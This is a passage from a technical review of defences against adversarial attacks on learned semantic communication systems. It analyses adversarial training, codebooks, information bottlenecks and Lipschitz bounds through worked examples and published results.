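On MNIST over the fading channel, RepObE raised accuracy under attack from about 80% to between 97% and 99%, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The small loss fits the linear example because most handwritten digits have bold strokes that a change of 0.016 can't hide, so the classifier has strong features to rely on. Photographs are harder, but the paper's comparison of clean accuracy with and without adversarial training covers only MNIST.

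The two research teams used different networks and channels, so their results of 68.7% and about 70% do not show which method is better. Both teams also used only five attack steps. An attack with more steps could find more harmful changes and lower both scores.

### Training on attacked text

For text, the simplest approach is to run the same loop on the embeddings. R-DeepSC, described in *A Robust Deep Learning Enabled Semantic Communication System for Text*, does this. But adversarial training covers only small disturbances to the embeddings, not the larger jumps that misspelt words can cause, so R-DeepSC also modifies self-attention, the mechanism in a Transformer that sets how much each word influences the representation of the others. The change is meant to limit a corrupted word's influence on the rest of the sentence.

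R-DeepSC handled both kinds of corruption much better than text systems designed only for channel noise. This is evidence for combining its two mechanisms, but it does not show how much of the gain came from adversarial training. The designers needed a second mechanism, which means they did not expect training on embeddings to protect against ordinary typing errors.

A more direct approach would train on sentences that an attacker could actually write. Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe training on "semantic neighborhoods", sets of inputs that differ in wording or layout but keep the same meaning. If *N*(*x*) is the set of acceptable rewordings of the sentence *x*, the objective becomes

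min over *θ* of the average of max over *x*′ in *N*(*x*) of ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*′), *y*).

The training loop would generate candidate rewordings, discard those that change the meaning, then update the weights on the one with the highest loss. For "the bridge is closed to lorries", candidates might include "the bridge is shut to trucks" and "lorries may not use the bridge". Testing 50 candidates would take 50 passes through the network, but the gradient estimate for word replacements could narrow the list first.

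The difficult step is discarding the sentences that change the meaning. If the filter accepts "the road is nearly clear" as a rewording of "the road is clear", training pushes the encoder to send the same message for both, which is the error an attacker wants. A filter that is too strict leaves out rewordings that an attacker might use. Pixel budgets avoid this problem because a change of four brightness steps almost never turns a picture of a person into one of an empty road.

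The evidence for this approach is weaker than the survey suggests. Zhang, Liang and colleagues cite *Robust Semantic Communications Against Semantic Noise* as an example of training on paraphrases, reorderings and similar edits. That paper mentions synonyms as a danger for text, but the training in its experiments uses gradient-based noise in CIFAR-10 photographs. Its gains support training on bounded pixel changes but don't show how well training on rewordings would work.

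The survey also describes a related method that needs less computation because it skips the search for the worst rewording. It trains the encoder to give paraphrases, or translations of the same sentence, nearby representations and the same final answer. This may suit small devices, but an encoder that treats typical paraphrases alike may still fail on the one an attacker picks.

### Worst-case design with a limited number of bits

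The objectives so far take the length of the message as given. In a communication system, the designer also has to decide what deserves space in it. Classical rate-distortion theory asks how little distortion is possible, on average, when a message may use at most *R* bits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe a minimax version that replaces the average with the worst case, and credit it to Wei, Xie and colleagues' *Robust Semantic Communication via Adversarial Training* (2025). In the notation used here, it can be written as

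min over encoders *f* and decoders *g* within *R* bits of E[max over *x*′ in *S*(*x*) of *d*(*x*, *g*(*f*(*x*′)))],

where *S*(*x*) is the set of inputs the attacker can substitute for *x*, E is the average over natural inputs, and *d* measures how much of the meaning is lost. For the camera, *d* could be 1 when the vehicle reaches the wrong decision and 0 otherwise.

In the example with 101 features, if the message can hold only one bit, an encoder designed for the average case sends the combined prediction from all the features, which is right 98.8% of the time on clean pictures. An encoder designed for the worst case sends the sign of the strong feature. Given more bits, it would still leave out the weak features, because the attacker can make them match the wrong class, but it could use the extra bits to protect the first one against noise. Robustness and compression therefore need not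 conflict, since leaving out details on which the decision should not depend can help with both.

The survey gives no experimental results for this formulation, so it is better evidence of what designers should optimize than of what they can achieve. According to the survey, researchers also rarely optimize robustness together with message length and delay. An encoder could therefore look robust in a paper only because it sends messages too long for its intended link.

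*Distributionally Robust Wireless Semantic Communication with Large AI Models* (2025) presents and tests a related system, WaSeCom, which trains against harmful shifts in both the data distribution and the channel. An inner level of training prepares the encoder for the worst shifts in its inputs, and an outer level keeps the resulting features decodable over a poor channel. On CIFAR-10, WaSeCom's performance declined more slowly than DeepJSCC's as the disturbances grew. On text attacked with FGSM, its BLEU scores were consistently higher than those of the comparison systems, though the paper describes the gains as modest.

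### Attacks that training did not include

Adversarial training prepares a system for the attacks it simulates, but an attacker can use others. Nan and colleagues note that new attacks have broken earlier defences. In the linear example, a classifier trained with ε = 0.05 keeps its weak features because they survive an attack of that size. At ε = 0.3, the attack reverses them, and they outweigh the strong feature in nearly every picture. The classifier then does far worse than one that uses only the strong feature.

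The benefit of adversarial training can also depend on where the attack occurs. Hu and colleagues found no obvious benefit against their universal disturbance at the receiver, although that disturbance did less harm than changes to the picture to begin with. Zhang, Liang and colleagues say that most defences assume a bounded disturbance and a single message. These defences give little guidance for an exchange of many messages, in which an attacker could learn from each reply and adjust the next attempt.

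Defenders reply that training on one strong attack can protect against many others. Zhang, Shao and colleagues describe PGD as a "universal first-order adversary", meaning a system that withstands it should also withstand other gradient-based attacks with the same budget. Some results fit this claim. Slim and colleagues trained DeepSC separately with FGSM, PGD and FGM, which scales the gradient itself instead of taking its sign, and all three restored much of the robustness to attacks on the embeddings. Hu and colleagues' system scored 68.7% against attacks computed for its own weights, but 82.3% and 85.3% against attacks computed for two other networks. An attacker without access to the model would therefore probably do less harm than the attack used in training.

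This reply is convincing only for attacks within the training budget. There is no particular reason to expect a system trained against changes of 0.016 per pixel to withstand a printed coat, which changes a small area of the image completely, and training with PGD on embeddings does not cover reworded sentences. Even within the budget, the reply assumes that PGD found strong attacks during training. A defence can also make gradients misleading without making the model safer, so tests with attacks designed around the defence are important.

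Another approach is to train on more kinds of attack. Nan and colleagues propose SemMixed, which trains the system against their own SemAdv interference as well as older attacks. Fallahreyhani and colleagues alter both the image and the received signal during training, and can aim each attack at the quality of the reconstructed image, at how a classifier labels it, or at both. Training on more attacks should close some of the gaps between separate defences, but it takes more computation and can further reduce accuracy on clean inputs, because a feature is safe to use only if it survives every attack in the mix. Designers also still have to choose which attacks to include, and an attacker needs only one effective method that they left out.

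Updating that list is harder once a system is in service. *A Robust Semantic Communication System for Image* (2024) argues that adversarial training forces engineers to retrain the downstream models that use the encoder's output. A camera's messages might feed braking systems from several manufacturers, and each would have to update its model whenever the encoder changed. The paper's system, DeepSC-RI, relies on its architecture to avoid this. One branch of its encoder extracts the most important details, another extracts broader features that are harder to disturb, and a third component combines them. In the WaSeCom team's tests, DeepSC-RI handled changes to the input but often performed worse over fading channels. The team attributes this to a lack of training for channel conditions.

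## The case for limiting what the message can express

Adversarial training changes what the encoder puts in the message but not the message's form. Another group of defences restricts that form. When the roadside camera's 16 numbers can take any value, a faint pattern in the picture can shift them slightly, and the vehicle's decoder receives the shifted numbers. Limiting the camera to a few fixed messages often prevents this, because the encoder rounds small shifts away. Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe this as shrinking the attacker's range of action, and add that compact messages suit devices with little power or bandwidth.

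A restricted message can also leave out detail, and an attacker gains nothing by changing parts of a picture that never affect the message. However, the restriction applies only to the encoder's output, and the encoder still reads the whole picture. The shortest useful message is the answer itself. For example, a camera that sorted pictures into ten classes could send only the class, which takes fewer than four bits, yet most attacks in computer vision target classifiers of this kind. A short message therefore protects the receiver only if it is also hard to make the encoder switch from one permitted message to another.

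### A masked codebook from 2022

Hu and colleagues built an early system of this kind, a masked VQ-VAE (vector-quantized variational autoencoder). It processes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels as follows:

1. The sender cuts the picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and discards half of them.
2. A Transformer turns each remaining patch into a feature vector *h*.
3. The sender replaces *h* with the nearest of 256 learned code vectors, which together form the codebook.
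4. It transmits only the index of that vector, which takes 8 bits.
5. The receiver looks up the index in its own copy of the codebook and passes the vector to the decoder.

During pre-training, the decoder has to reconstruct the missing patches from the others, so the encoder learns how the parts of a picture fit together. Engineers then replace the decoder with one for the actual task, such as classification, and fine-tune the system briefly.

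Masking removes part of the attack along with part of the picture. Attack patterns fall more often on patches that show the main object, so the team masked the worst-affected patches more often than the rest, although those patches are also likely to matter for the answer. With an attack budget of ε = 0.008 per value, accuracy rose as the system kept more of the picture. With ε = 0.016, accuracy peaked when the system kept half, because keeping more than half added more harmful noise than useful information. A designer who expects weak attacks, or none, should therefore mask less.

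The nearest-vector lookup complicates training. A tiny change in *h* usually leaves the chosen vector *e* the same, so the gradient through the lookup is zero almost everywhere. Hu and colleagues copy the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output, as if the lookup were not there, and train with a loss in three parts:

‖*x̂* − *y*‖² + ‖ng[*h*] − *e*‖² + β‖*h* − ng[*e*]‖².

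Here *x̂* is the system's output, *y* is its target, and "ng" (no gradient) marks a quantity that the training algorithm treats as a constant. The first term trains the encoder and decoder to produce the right output. The second moves each code vector towards the features that select it. The third, weighted by β, moves the features towards their code vectors, which stops the encoder's output from growing faster than the codebook can adjust.

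Another loss term spreads the code vectors apart. If the columns of a matrix *E* are the code vectors scaled to length 1, each entry of *E*ᵀ*E* is the cosine of the angle between two of them. Adding ‖*E*ᵀ*E*‖ to the loss pushes these cosines towards zero, so the vectors become nearly perpendicular. The point halfway between two vectors of length 1 is 0.5 from each when the angle between them is 60 degrees, and 0.71 from each when it is 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, a feature that starts at its code vector therefore has to move 41% further before the sender picks the other one.

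The last component, the feature-importance module, targets the rarely used features that attacked pictures activate even after adversarial training. It averages each feature's values, combines the averages with the current SNR, and learns to weight each feature by how much it contributes to the right answer. In the team's tests, the module largely prevented this activation. For classification, the weights also depend on the class. Training uses the true class, but once deployed the system has only its own prediction, so an attack that changes the prediction also makes the system apply the wrong weights.

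### What the 2022 results show

Hu and colleagues' main test, at ε = 0.016, covered the full system, adversarial training included. The team also tried some attacks on a network other than the one they were computed for:

| System under attack | Attack computed for the codebook system | Attack computed for the Transformer | Attack computed for the ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked codebook system | 68.7% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
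| Undefended Transformer | not reported | 9.5% | 75.3% |
| Undefended ResNet | not reported | 67.2% | 8.2% |

The codebook system's advantage is about 60 percentage points when the attacker knows the model, but only 10 to 15 points when the attacker builds the attack on a different one. The undefended Transformer still classified three-quarters of the pictures correctly when the attack was built on the ResNet. The defence is therefore most useful against attackers who have the weights or a close copy of them.

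These results do not show how much the codebook contributed. The codebook system did better than a continuous one that used a similar Transformer and also had adversarial training, but the two also differed in masking and the importance module. None of the comparison systems combined masking with continuous features.

Hu and colleagues found that larger codebooks resisted attacks better, although 16 vectors were enough for accurate classification. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that fewer possible messages mean more safety. They attribute the result to larger codebooks representing the pictures better. Even the 256-vector codebook allows an enormous number of messages, since 98 patches at 8 bits each make 784 bits, and an attacker needs to reach only one message that decodes to the wrong class.

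The savings in bandwidth are clearer, although smaller than the team reports. At 4 bits per symbol, the message takes 196 symbols. The team calculates that a JPEG copy protected by LDPC, a standard error-correcting code, would take 53,760, so the codebook message is only 0.36% as long. However, the JPEG figure includes the code's redundant bits, which double its length, and the codebook figure does not. With the same redundancy, the codebook message would take 392 symbols. CIFAR-10 pictures also have only 32 by 32 pixels, so the JPEG figure is for an enlarged copy. Sending the original 3,072 values uncompressed, with the same error protection, would take 12,288 symbols, which is still about 31 times as many as the codebook message needs.

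### How much rounding can guarantee

Suppose each feature has two numbers, and the codebook contains (1, 0) for an empty road and (0, 1) for a person. The encoder produces the feature (0.9, 0.1) for a picture of an empty road. The nearest code vector is (1, 0), and it stays the nearest until the feature crosses the line where its two numbers are equal. The closest point on that line is (0.5, 0.5), so the distance to the boundary is

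√(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57.

If an attack moves the feature by less than 0.57, the receiver still gets exactly (1, 0), as it would without the attack. A continuous system would pass the shift on to the decoder.

The question is whether the attacker can move the feature that far. With ε = 0.016, an attacker can change a 224-by-224 colour picture by an ℓ2 length of up to

√150,528 × 0.016 ≈ 6.2.

The encoder's Lipschitz constant *L* is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change, so an input change of length 6.2 moves the feature by at most 6.2*L*. The Lipschitz bound guarantees that the index stays the same only if 6.2*L* is less than 0.57, the feature's distance to the boundary. *L* must therefore be below about 0.09, which means the encoder must shrink every change to less than a tenth of its length. The codebook loss doesn't require this. An encoder with *L* = 1, which never magnifies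 a change, could still move the feature about eleven times the distance to the boundary.

Masking half the picture reduces the attacker's reach only from 6.2 to 4.4, because the length grows with the square root of the number of values. Multiplying every feature and code vector by ten doesn't help by itself either, because it raises the distance to the boundary to 5.7 but also raises *L* tenfold. The orthogonality term controls angles, not lengths, so it cannot provide the guarantee without a limit on *L*.

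Rounding also makes some errors worse. If the feature starts at (0.51, 0.49), a shift of length 0.03 can take it to (0.49, 0.51). The receiver then gets (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), an error of length 1.41, or about 50 times the shift. Spreading the code vectors apart makes it harder to push a feature across the boundary between them, but increases the error when that happens. A codebook therefore works best when the encoder keeps clean features well away from the boundaries and responds weakly to changes in the picture.

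### Codebooks under stronger attacks

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested what happens without such an encoder. Image tokenizers turn pictures into codebook indices for larger AI models. They involve no radio channel, but they use the same nearest-vector lookup as Hu and colleagues' system. The team attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and used the same gradient-copying trick to get past the lookup.

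One tokenizer, UniTok, uses eight codebooks of 4,096 vectors each. Its average accuracy on three sets of photographs was 84.1% on clean pictures and 0.0% on pictures attacked with a budget of 2/255, half of what Hu and colleagues allowed, so rounding to codebook vectors alone gave no measurable protection.

The team also devised an attack that needs neither the correct answer nor the codebook. It looks for the change *δ* that moves the features *h*ᵢ furthest from their original positions:

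max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ(*x* + *δ*) − *h*ᵢ(*x*)‖².

Because the attack targets the features, it works whatever the receiver does with them. A variant moves the features towards those of a picture the attacker chooses. A language model given the resulting indices described that picture instead of the real one.

A second tokenizer, TiTok, describes a picture with 128 indices. At a budget of 4/255, attacks that failed to change the final answer still altered about 125 of them. Many of the new code vectors must have had nearly the same effect on the receiving model as the old ones. Counting changed indices can therefore exaggerate the damage, although the message is guaranteed to be unchanged if none of its indices change.

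The team then trained only the encoder, keeping the codebook and everything after it fixed. The objective requires the features of an attacked picture to stay close to those that the original encoder produced for the clean picture:

min over *θ* of the average of max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ^θ(*x* + *δ*) − *h*ᵢ^orig(*x*)‖².

This is adversarial training with a different target, the original features instead of the correct answer. For UniTok, the average accuracies were:

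| Budget used in training | Clean pictures | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

Training at 8/255 recovered half the pictures under the stronger attack but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 6 points. Training with larger perturbations lowered clean accuracy further and improved accuracy under attack little or not at all. After training at 8/255 or above, the feature attack on average no longer changed any of TiTok's 128 indices. The lookup did help here, because it erased the small shifts that remained.

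The method also keeps the new features close to the old ones, so the models that receive them can be used without retraining. When the team instead trained a tokenizer end to end with a classifier for one dataset, it did better on that dataset. But in a different system, it reduced accuracy on clean pictures in one retrieval task from 69.2% to 31.8%, while the encoder trained to preserve features scored 58.0%.

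Recent work on codebooks for radio links aims instead to limit the damage when noise flips bits in an index. *A Theoretically-Grounded Codebook for Digital Semantic Communications* (2025) trains the system for this. At an SNR of 10 dB, it improved reconstructed pictures over earlier codebook designs by 24.1% on PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy, and by 46.5% on LPIPS, which estimates how similar two pictures look to a person. Good results against bit flips are weak evidence of robustness to crafted pictures, because the errors differ. A flipped bit can turn index 5 into index 133 however far apart their vectors are, while a crafted picture moves the feature itself and reaches nearby vectors most easily. The design also encourages equal use of all the code vectors so that each index carries as much information as possible, which helps efficiency but is nearly the opposite of limiting what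 a message can express.

### Keeping only what the task needs

The information bottleneck is a more principled way to limit a message. In its usual form, the designer looks for an encoder that maximizes

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) − β*I*(*X*; *Z*),

where *X* is the input, *Z* the message and *Y* the correct answer. The mutual information *I* measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a message that helps predict the answer. The second charges β for every bit the message reveals about the input. If the camera's message includes one bit for whether the sky is cloudy, and clouds have nothing to do with pedestrians, the bit adds nothing to the first term and costs β. The encoder should drop it, and an attacker who changes the sky then achieves nothing.

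Advocates apply this reasoning to attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024) describe the idea that a network learning to compress its input will treat adversarial changes as redundant information and discard them. A faint pattern across the picture does not help identify a pedestrian, so an encoder trained to save bits should ignore it.

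The weakness is that the objective measures usefulness on natural pictures, so compression discards irrelevant detail but can keep highly relevant detail that attackers exploit. In the earlier example with 101 features, suppose the message has only one bit and the two classes are equally common. The strong feature's sign then carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer, and the sign of the weak features' average carries 0.84. Both use one bit, so the bottleneck favours the weak features at any value of β, even though an attacker can reverse them.

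Furutanpey and colleagues tested how well the idea works in practice. They compared ordinary image classifiers with two kinds of bottleneck. The deep version compresses the output of the second-to-last layer, when the network has nearly reached an answer. The shallow version replaces only the first few layers with a small encoder of 100,000 to 150,000 parameters, which a cheap camera could run. With a network called ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the attacks reduced accuracy by the following percentage points:

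| Attack | No bottleneck | Shallow bottleneck | Deep bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.6 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner (smallest change that alters the answer) | 88.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Elastic-net (similar, but favours changing few pixels) | 85.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Saliency map (large changes to the most influential pixels) | 85.1 | 19.6 | 16.1 |

Both bottlenecks helped, but the deep one helped more and sent far less data, about 32 bits per picture compared with 581 for the shallow one. The team suggests that a deeper encoder has more layers in which to discard redundant detail. A shallow encoder also has to keep details for tasks that nobody has specified yet, which gives an attacker more to change. But a deep bottleneck requires the sender to run almost the whole network, and many senders, such as small devices, lack the computing power.

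The size of the gains is doubtful. Some of the reported losses exceed the average clean accuracy of about 85%, so the figures are more reliable as a ranking than as exact measurements. The study did not use PGD or an attack designed around the bottleneck. The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks have no fixed budget and should keep searching until they find a change that works, so losses of only 7 to 9 points may mean that the search stopped too soon or followed misleading gradients.

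Another test by the team supports this caution. On MNIST, they used an attack that tries to make the encoder represent a digit as a different, chosen one, in this case a 1. About 1,000 of the 10,000 test pictures really show a 1. Under attack, the ordinary ResNet-50 answered "1" for 879 pictures and the version with a deep bottleneck for 1,126. With the smaller ResNet-18, the count was 927 without the bottleneck and 1,802 with it. The bottleneck made it easier to steer the system towards a chosen answer. Like the feature attack on tokenizers, this attack targeted the representation instead of the final decision, so tests that attack only the final decision can miss a weakness in the encoder.

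*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) combines the bottleneck with adversarial training. It trains a small "student" network to imitate two larger "teachers", one accurate on clean pictures and one already hardened against attacks. Because mutual information is hard to compute, the method replaces the objective's two terms with a reward for matching the teachers' answers and a penalty for differences between the student's internal features and theirs. The best versions classified about 84% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and about 52% under AutoAttack. The paper cites research concluding that the robustness comes from adversarial training and that imitation only passes it on to the student.

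Its results for smaller students matter for senders with little computing power. Under AutoAttack, an earlier version of the method, which had only the hardened teacher, produced 53.5% accuracy in a student with 21 million parameters but 44.3% in one with 1 million. The shallow encoders in Furutanpey and colleagues' study are about a tenth the size of the smaller student.

Researchers in semantic communication have recently extended the bottleneck in other directions. *More Interactions Make Communications More Efficient* (2026) adapts it to a series of decisions, in which each message can build on earlier ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TOIB*, adapt it to several senders and add a term that keeps their messages distinct. They report better performance at low SNR and less interference between users. These gains do not show that the method would resist a crafted picture, because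 neither noise nor another user's message is designed to exploit the encoder's weaknesses.

### Making the encoder less sensitive

The codebook example needed an encoder with a small Lipschitz constant, and designers can limit this constant directly. An encoder *f* has the constant *L* if

‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ *L*‖*δ*‖

for every input *x* and every change *δ*. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies the idea to object detection, explains how to enforce it layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, its constant for ℓ2 lengths is the spectral norm of *W*, the most that *W* can stretch any vector. Dividing *W* by this norm gives the layer a constant of 1. Constants multiply from layer to layer, so a network in which every layer has a constant of at most 1 also has a constant of at most 1. Unlike adversarial training, this gives a guarantee that does not depend on finding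 the worst attack.

The guarantee can make the encoder less capable. Suppose a layer stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and halves another. Dividing by 3 returns the first direction to its original length but shrinks the second to about 0.17 of its original length. After five such layers, information in the second direction is scaled down to about 0.0001 of its original size and is practically lost. *LipSSD* describes the same effect on gradients, which fade as they pass back through the network. Orthogonal layers avoid this because they rotate vectors without changing their length.

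For large pictures, an ℓ2 guarantee that covers every change an ℓ∞ attacker can make may also be impossible to achieve. A distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 20 tall covers 600 colour values. If each differs by 0.4 from the asphalt behind, the pictures with and without the pedestrian are √600 × 0.4 ≈ 9.8 apart in ℓ2 length, and the picture halfway between them is 4.9 from each. An encoder that guaranteed its message against every change of length up to 6.2 would have to send both "occupied" and "clear" for this halfway picture, which is impossible. The attacker in this example could not produce that picture, because doing so would mean changing some values by 0.2, and the budget allows only 0.016. The ℓ2 bound fails here because it also covers large changes to a few pixels. A designer who faces an ℓ∞ attacker needs a bound on how far the message can move when no single value changes by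 more than the budget.

A milder approach penalizes sensitivity without bounding it. The Jacobian *J* is a table of the rates at which each number in the message changes as each input value changes. Training then minimizes

ℓ + λ‖*J*(*x*)‖²,

where ‖*J*‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the roadside camera, *J* has 16 × 150,528 entries, about 2.4 million, so training would estimate the sum from random combinations of its rows instead of computing every entry. The penalty applies only at the training pictures. An encoder could be insensitive at each of them and still change sharply a short distance away.

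Zhang, Liang and colleagues list Jacobian, spectral and Lipschitz penalties among the defences for semantic encoders, but the works they cite for these penalties are about AI security in general. Two recent papers apply related penalties to communication systems for other purposes. *Effective Depth in Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses networks that repeat the same step until their internal state settles, with a Jacobian penalty to help them settle. The penalty limits how strongly the next state depends on the current one, not how strongly the message depends on the picture.

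Park, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Joint Source Channel Coding for Task-Oriented Semantic Communications*, want the receiver's answer to stay the same when noise alters the message. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For a message *z* and a small disturbance *n*,

*D* ≈ ½ *n*ᵀ*F*(*z*)*n*,

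where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, describes how quickly the decoder's probabilities change in each direction. If *n* is random noise with variance σ² in every number, the average of *D* is (σ²/2) · Tr *F*(*z*), where Tr *F* is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The team adds this average to the training loss, so the penalty is stronger for noisier channels. It improved classification accuracy across several systems and channel conditions, and it adds no computation once the system is in service.

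An attacker does not choose directions at random, though. Suppose one decoder has a sensitivity of 0.1 in each of the message's 16 directions, and another has 1.6 in a single direction and none in the rest. Both sums are 1.6, so the penalty is the same for both decoders, and random noise affects them equally on average. But a push in the second decoder's sensitive direction causes 16 times the change that the same push would cause in the first. Defending against crafted signals would require a penalty on the largest sensitivity instead of the sum. The method also addresses only the effects of changes to the message, so it does not limit how far a crafted picture can move the message itself.

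An encoder has to react strongly to a pedestrian and weakly to a coat's pattern, so uniform smoothness may not be the right aim. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) sets different limits on sensitivity for layers with different roles, such as the encoder's. This gives designers more control, but they still have to decide which changes the encoder should react to.

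### One message for many wordings

The cheaper alternative to training on the worst rewordings, which gives paraphrases similar messages, is called consistency regularization. If *x*′ is a paraphrase of the sentence *x*, it trains the encoder *f* and decoder *g* to minimize

ℓ(*g*(*f*(*x*)), *y*) + λ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖².

The second term pulls the messages for the two wordings together. An encoder could minimize it by sending the same message for every sentence, but the decoder could not then recover the meaning, so the first term would be large. With a codebook, the method could remove differences in wording from the message altogether. If "the bridge is closed to lorries" and "the bridge is shut to trucks" produce features nearest to the same code vectors, the receiver gets identical messages, and an attacker gains nothing by replacing one wording with the other.

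Zhang, Liang and colleagues credit the approach to two papers on robust text systems. The first presents R-DeepSC, which improves robustness to corrupted words, but this is only indirect evidence about paraphrases. The clearest support comes from images, where Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained the encoder to give clean and attacked pictures similar features. However, they searched for the most harmful attacked version of each picture, a step that consistency training on text does not include.

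A guarantee for text needs its own measure of distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with limited Lipschitz constants, describes a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that counts token edits, such as insertions, deletions and replacements. The method limits how much an edit can change each layer's output, so one pass through the network gives a number of edits up to which the answer cannot change.

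A guarantee against a few edits suits misspellings and stray characters better than changes of meaning. "The road is now clear" and "the road is not clear" differ by one word, so an encoder with a guarantee against any single replacement would have to treat them alike. "Lorries may not use the bridge" means the same as "the bridge is closed to lorries" but is many edits away from it, so a guarantee for one or two edits would not cover it. The designer would need a distance measure that is small between sentences with the same meaning and large between sentences with different ones, which is much the same problem that the encoder has to solve.

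## The case that training on a noisy channel already protects the message

In March 2026, Zhang, Shao and colleagues disputed the assumption that learned systems are fragile, which leads designers to add adversarial training, codebooks and limits on sensitivity. They argue that DeepJSCC differs from an ordinary image classifier because its decoder receives noisy messages throughout training. A decoder that rebuilds nearly the same picture from many noisy versions of a message must be fairly insensitive to changes in it, and this should also weaken the changes that an attacker chooses. They add that other researchers have called learned systems more vulnerable than classical ones without ever attacking a classical system equally hard.

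Their white-box attacker adds a disturbance *s* to the received signal. The attack power *ρ* is the average of ‖*s*‖², and they look for the smallest *ρ* that raises the average distortion to a target *D**. For images, the distortion is the squared error summed over all values.

### From a smooth decoder to a minimum attack power

Let *G* be the decoder's Lipschitz constant. A disturbance of length ‖*s*‖ then moves the rebuilt picture by at most *G*‖*s*‖. Noise and compression have already put the rebuilt picture some distance from the original, and the attack can increase that distance by no more than *G*‖*s*‖. If *D*₀ is the average distortion without the attack and *D*₁ the distortion with it,

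√*D*₁ ≤ √*D*₀ + *G*√*ρ*.

An attacker who wants *D*₁ to reach *D** therefore needs

*ρ* ≥ (√*D** − √*D*₀)² / *G*².

This holds whenever *D** is larger than *D*₀. The paper derives it with a linear approximation that is accurate only for small attacks, but the argument from distances gives the same result for attacks of any size.

The next step replaces *D*₀ with a formula. The channel adds noise of variance *σ*² to each of the *N* transmitted numbers. If the noise is small, it changes the decoder's output by *Jω*, where *ω* is the noise and *J* is the decoder's Jacobian. *J* stretches changes by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. On average, the squared length of *Jω* is *σ*² times the sum of their squares. There are at most *N* of them and none exceeds *G*, so the noise adds at most *N*σ²*G*² to the distortion. If noise is the only source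 of error, the attacker needs

*ρ* ≥ (√*D** / *G* − √(*N*σ²))².

The team's main image test used *N* = 768 and an average signal power of 1 per number. At an SNR of 12 dB, *σ*² is about 0.063 and the total noise energy *N*σ² is about 48.5. The target was a PSNR of 15 dB, which is a mean squared error of 0.032 per value, or about 97 for the 3,072 values of a picture. For *G* = 1, the bound is

(9.85 − 6.96)² ≈ 8.3.

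For *G* = 1.2, it is

(8.21 − 6.96)² ≈ 1.6.

A 20% increase in *G* thus removes more than 80% of the guarantee. The guarantee falls to zero at *G* ≈ 1.41, because the target distortion is then no larger than *G*²*N*σ². For larger *G*, the formula squares a negative number, so the positive values it gives, such as 4.1 for *G* = 2, are not valid guarantees.

### A limit that applies to both systems

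To show that classical systems are weaker, the team also needs an upper limit on the power required to disrupt them. They consider an attacker who simply adds more random noise. A cleverer attacker would need no more power than this, so the noise attack supplies the limit. The calculation has three steps:

1. Extra noise of energy *ρ* reduces the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry, to (*N*/2) log(1 + *ηN*σ² / (*N*σ² + *ρ*)), where *η* is the SNR as a plain ratio.
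2. Describing a source of *M* values with a total squared error of *D* takes at least (*M*/2) log(*M*Θ/*D*). The entropy power Θ is larger for sources that are harder to compress.
3. Once the second quantity exceeds the first, the system can no longer keep its distortion down to *D*.

Solving for the attack power gives

*ρ* ≤ *ηN*σ² / ((*M*Θ/*D**)^(*M*/*N*) − 1) − *N*σ².

The paper concludes that semantic communication is more robust whenever its lower bound exceeds this upper bound for classical systems. However, the upper bound comes from Shannon's limits, which apply to every system that uses the channel. Noise that forces a distortion of *D** on the best possible classical code also forces it on DeepJSCC. A correct lower bound for the semantic system can therefore never exceed the upper bound.

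Suppose *M*Θ is 194, twice the target distortion. *M*/*N* is 4 in the image test, so the upper bound is 768/(2⁴ − 1) − 48.5 ≈ 2.7. The lower bound for a decoder with *G* = 1 was 8.3, which seems to satisfy the paper's condition easily, but the two bounds conflict because no decoder for this source could have *G* = 1 and also lose nothing to compression. Even without an attack, no system could bring this source's distortion below about 96 at 12 dB, and extra noise with an energy of 2.7 would raise any system's distortion to at least 97.

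The paper also counts cases in which the upper bound is negative as wins for semantic communication, on the grounds that the classical system can't reach the target distortion. If the target is below Shannon's limit, DeepJSCC can't reach it either. If the target is above *M*Θ, the second step doesn't require sending any information, and the formula no longer applies. The theory therefore doesn't show that either system is more robust, and the comparison has to rest on experiments.

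### Does noise make the decoder smooth?

The claim about training is separate from this comparison and could still be right. Zhang, Shao and colleagues reason that training for low distortion must force *G* to be small, because noise adds at most *N*σ²*G*² to the distortion. But the inequality shows only that a small *G* is enough to keep the effect of noise low, not that it is necessary.

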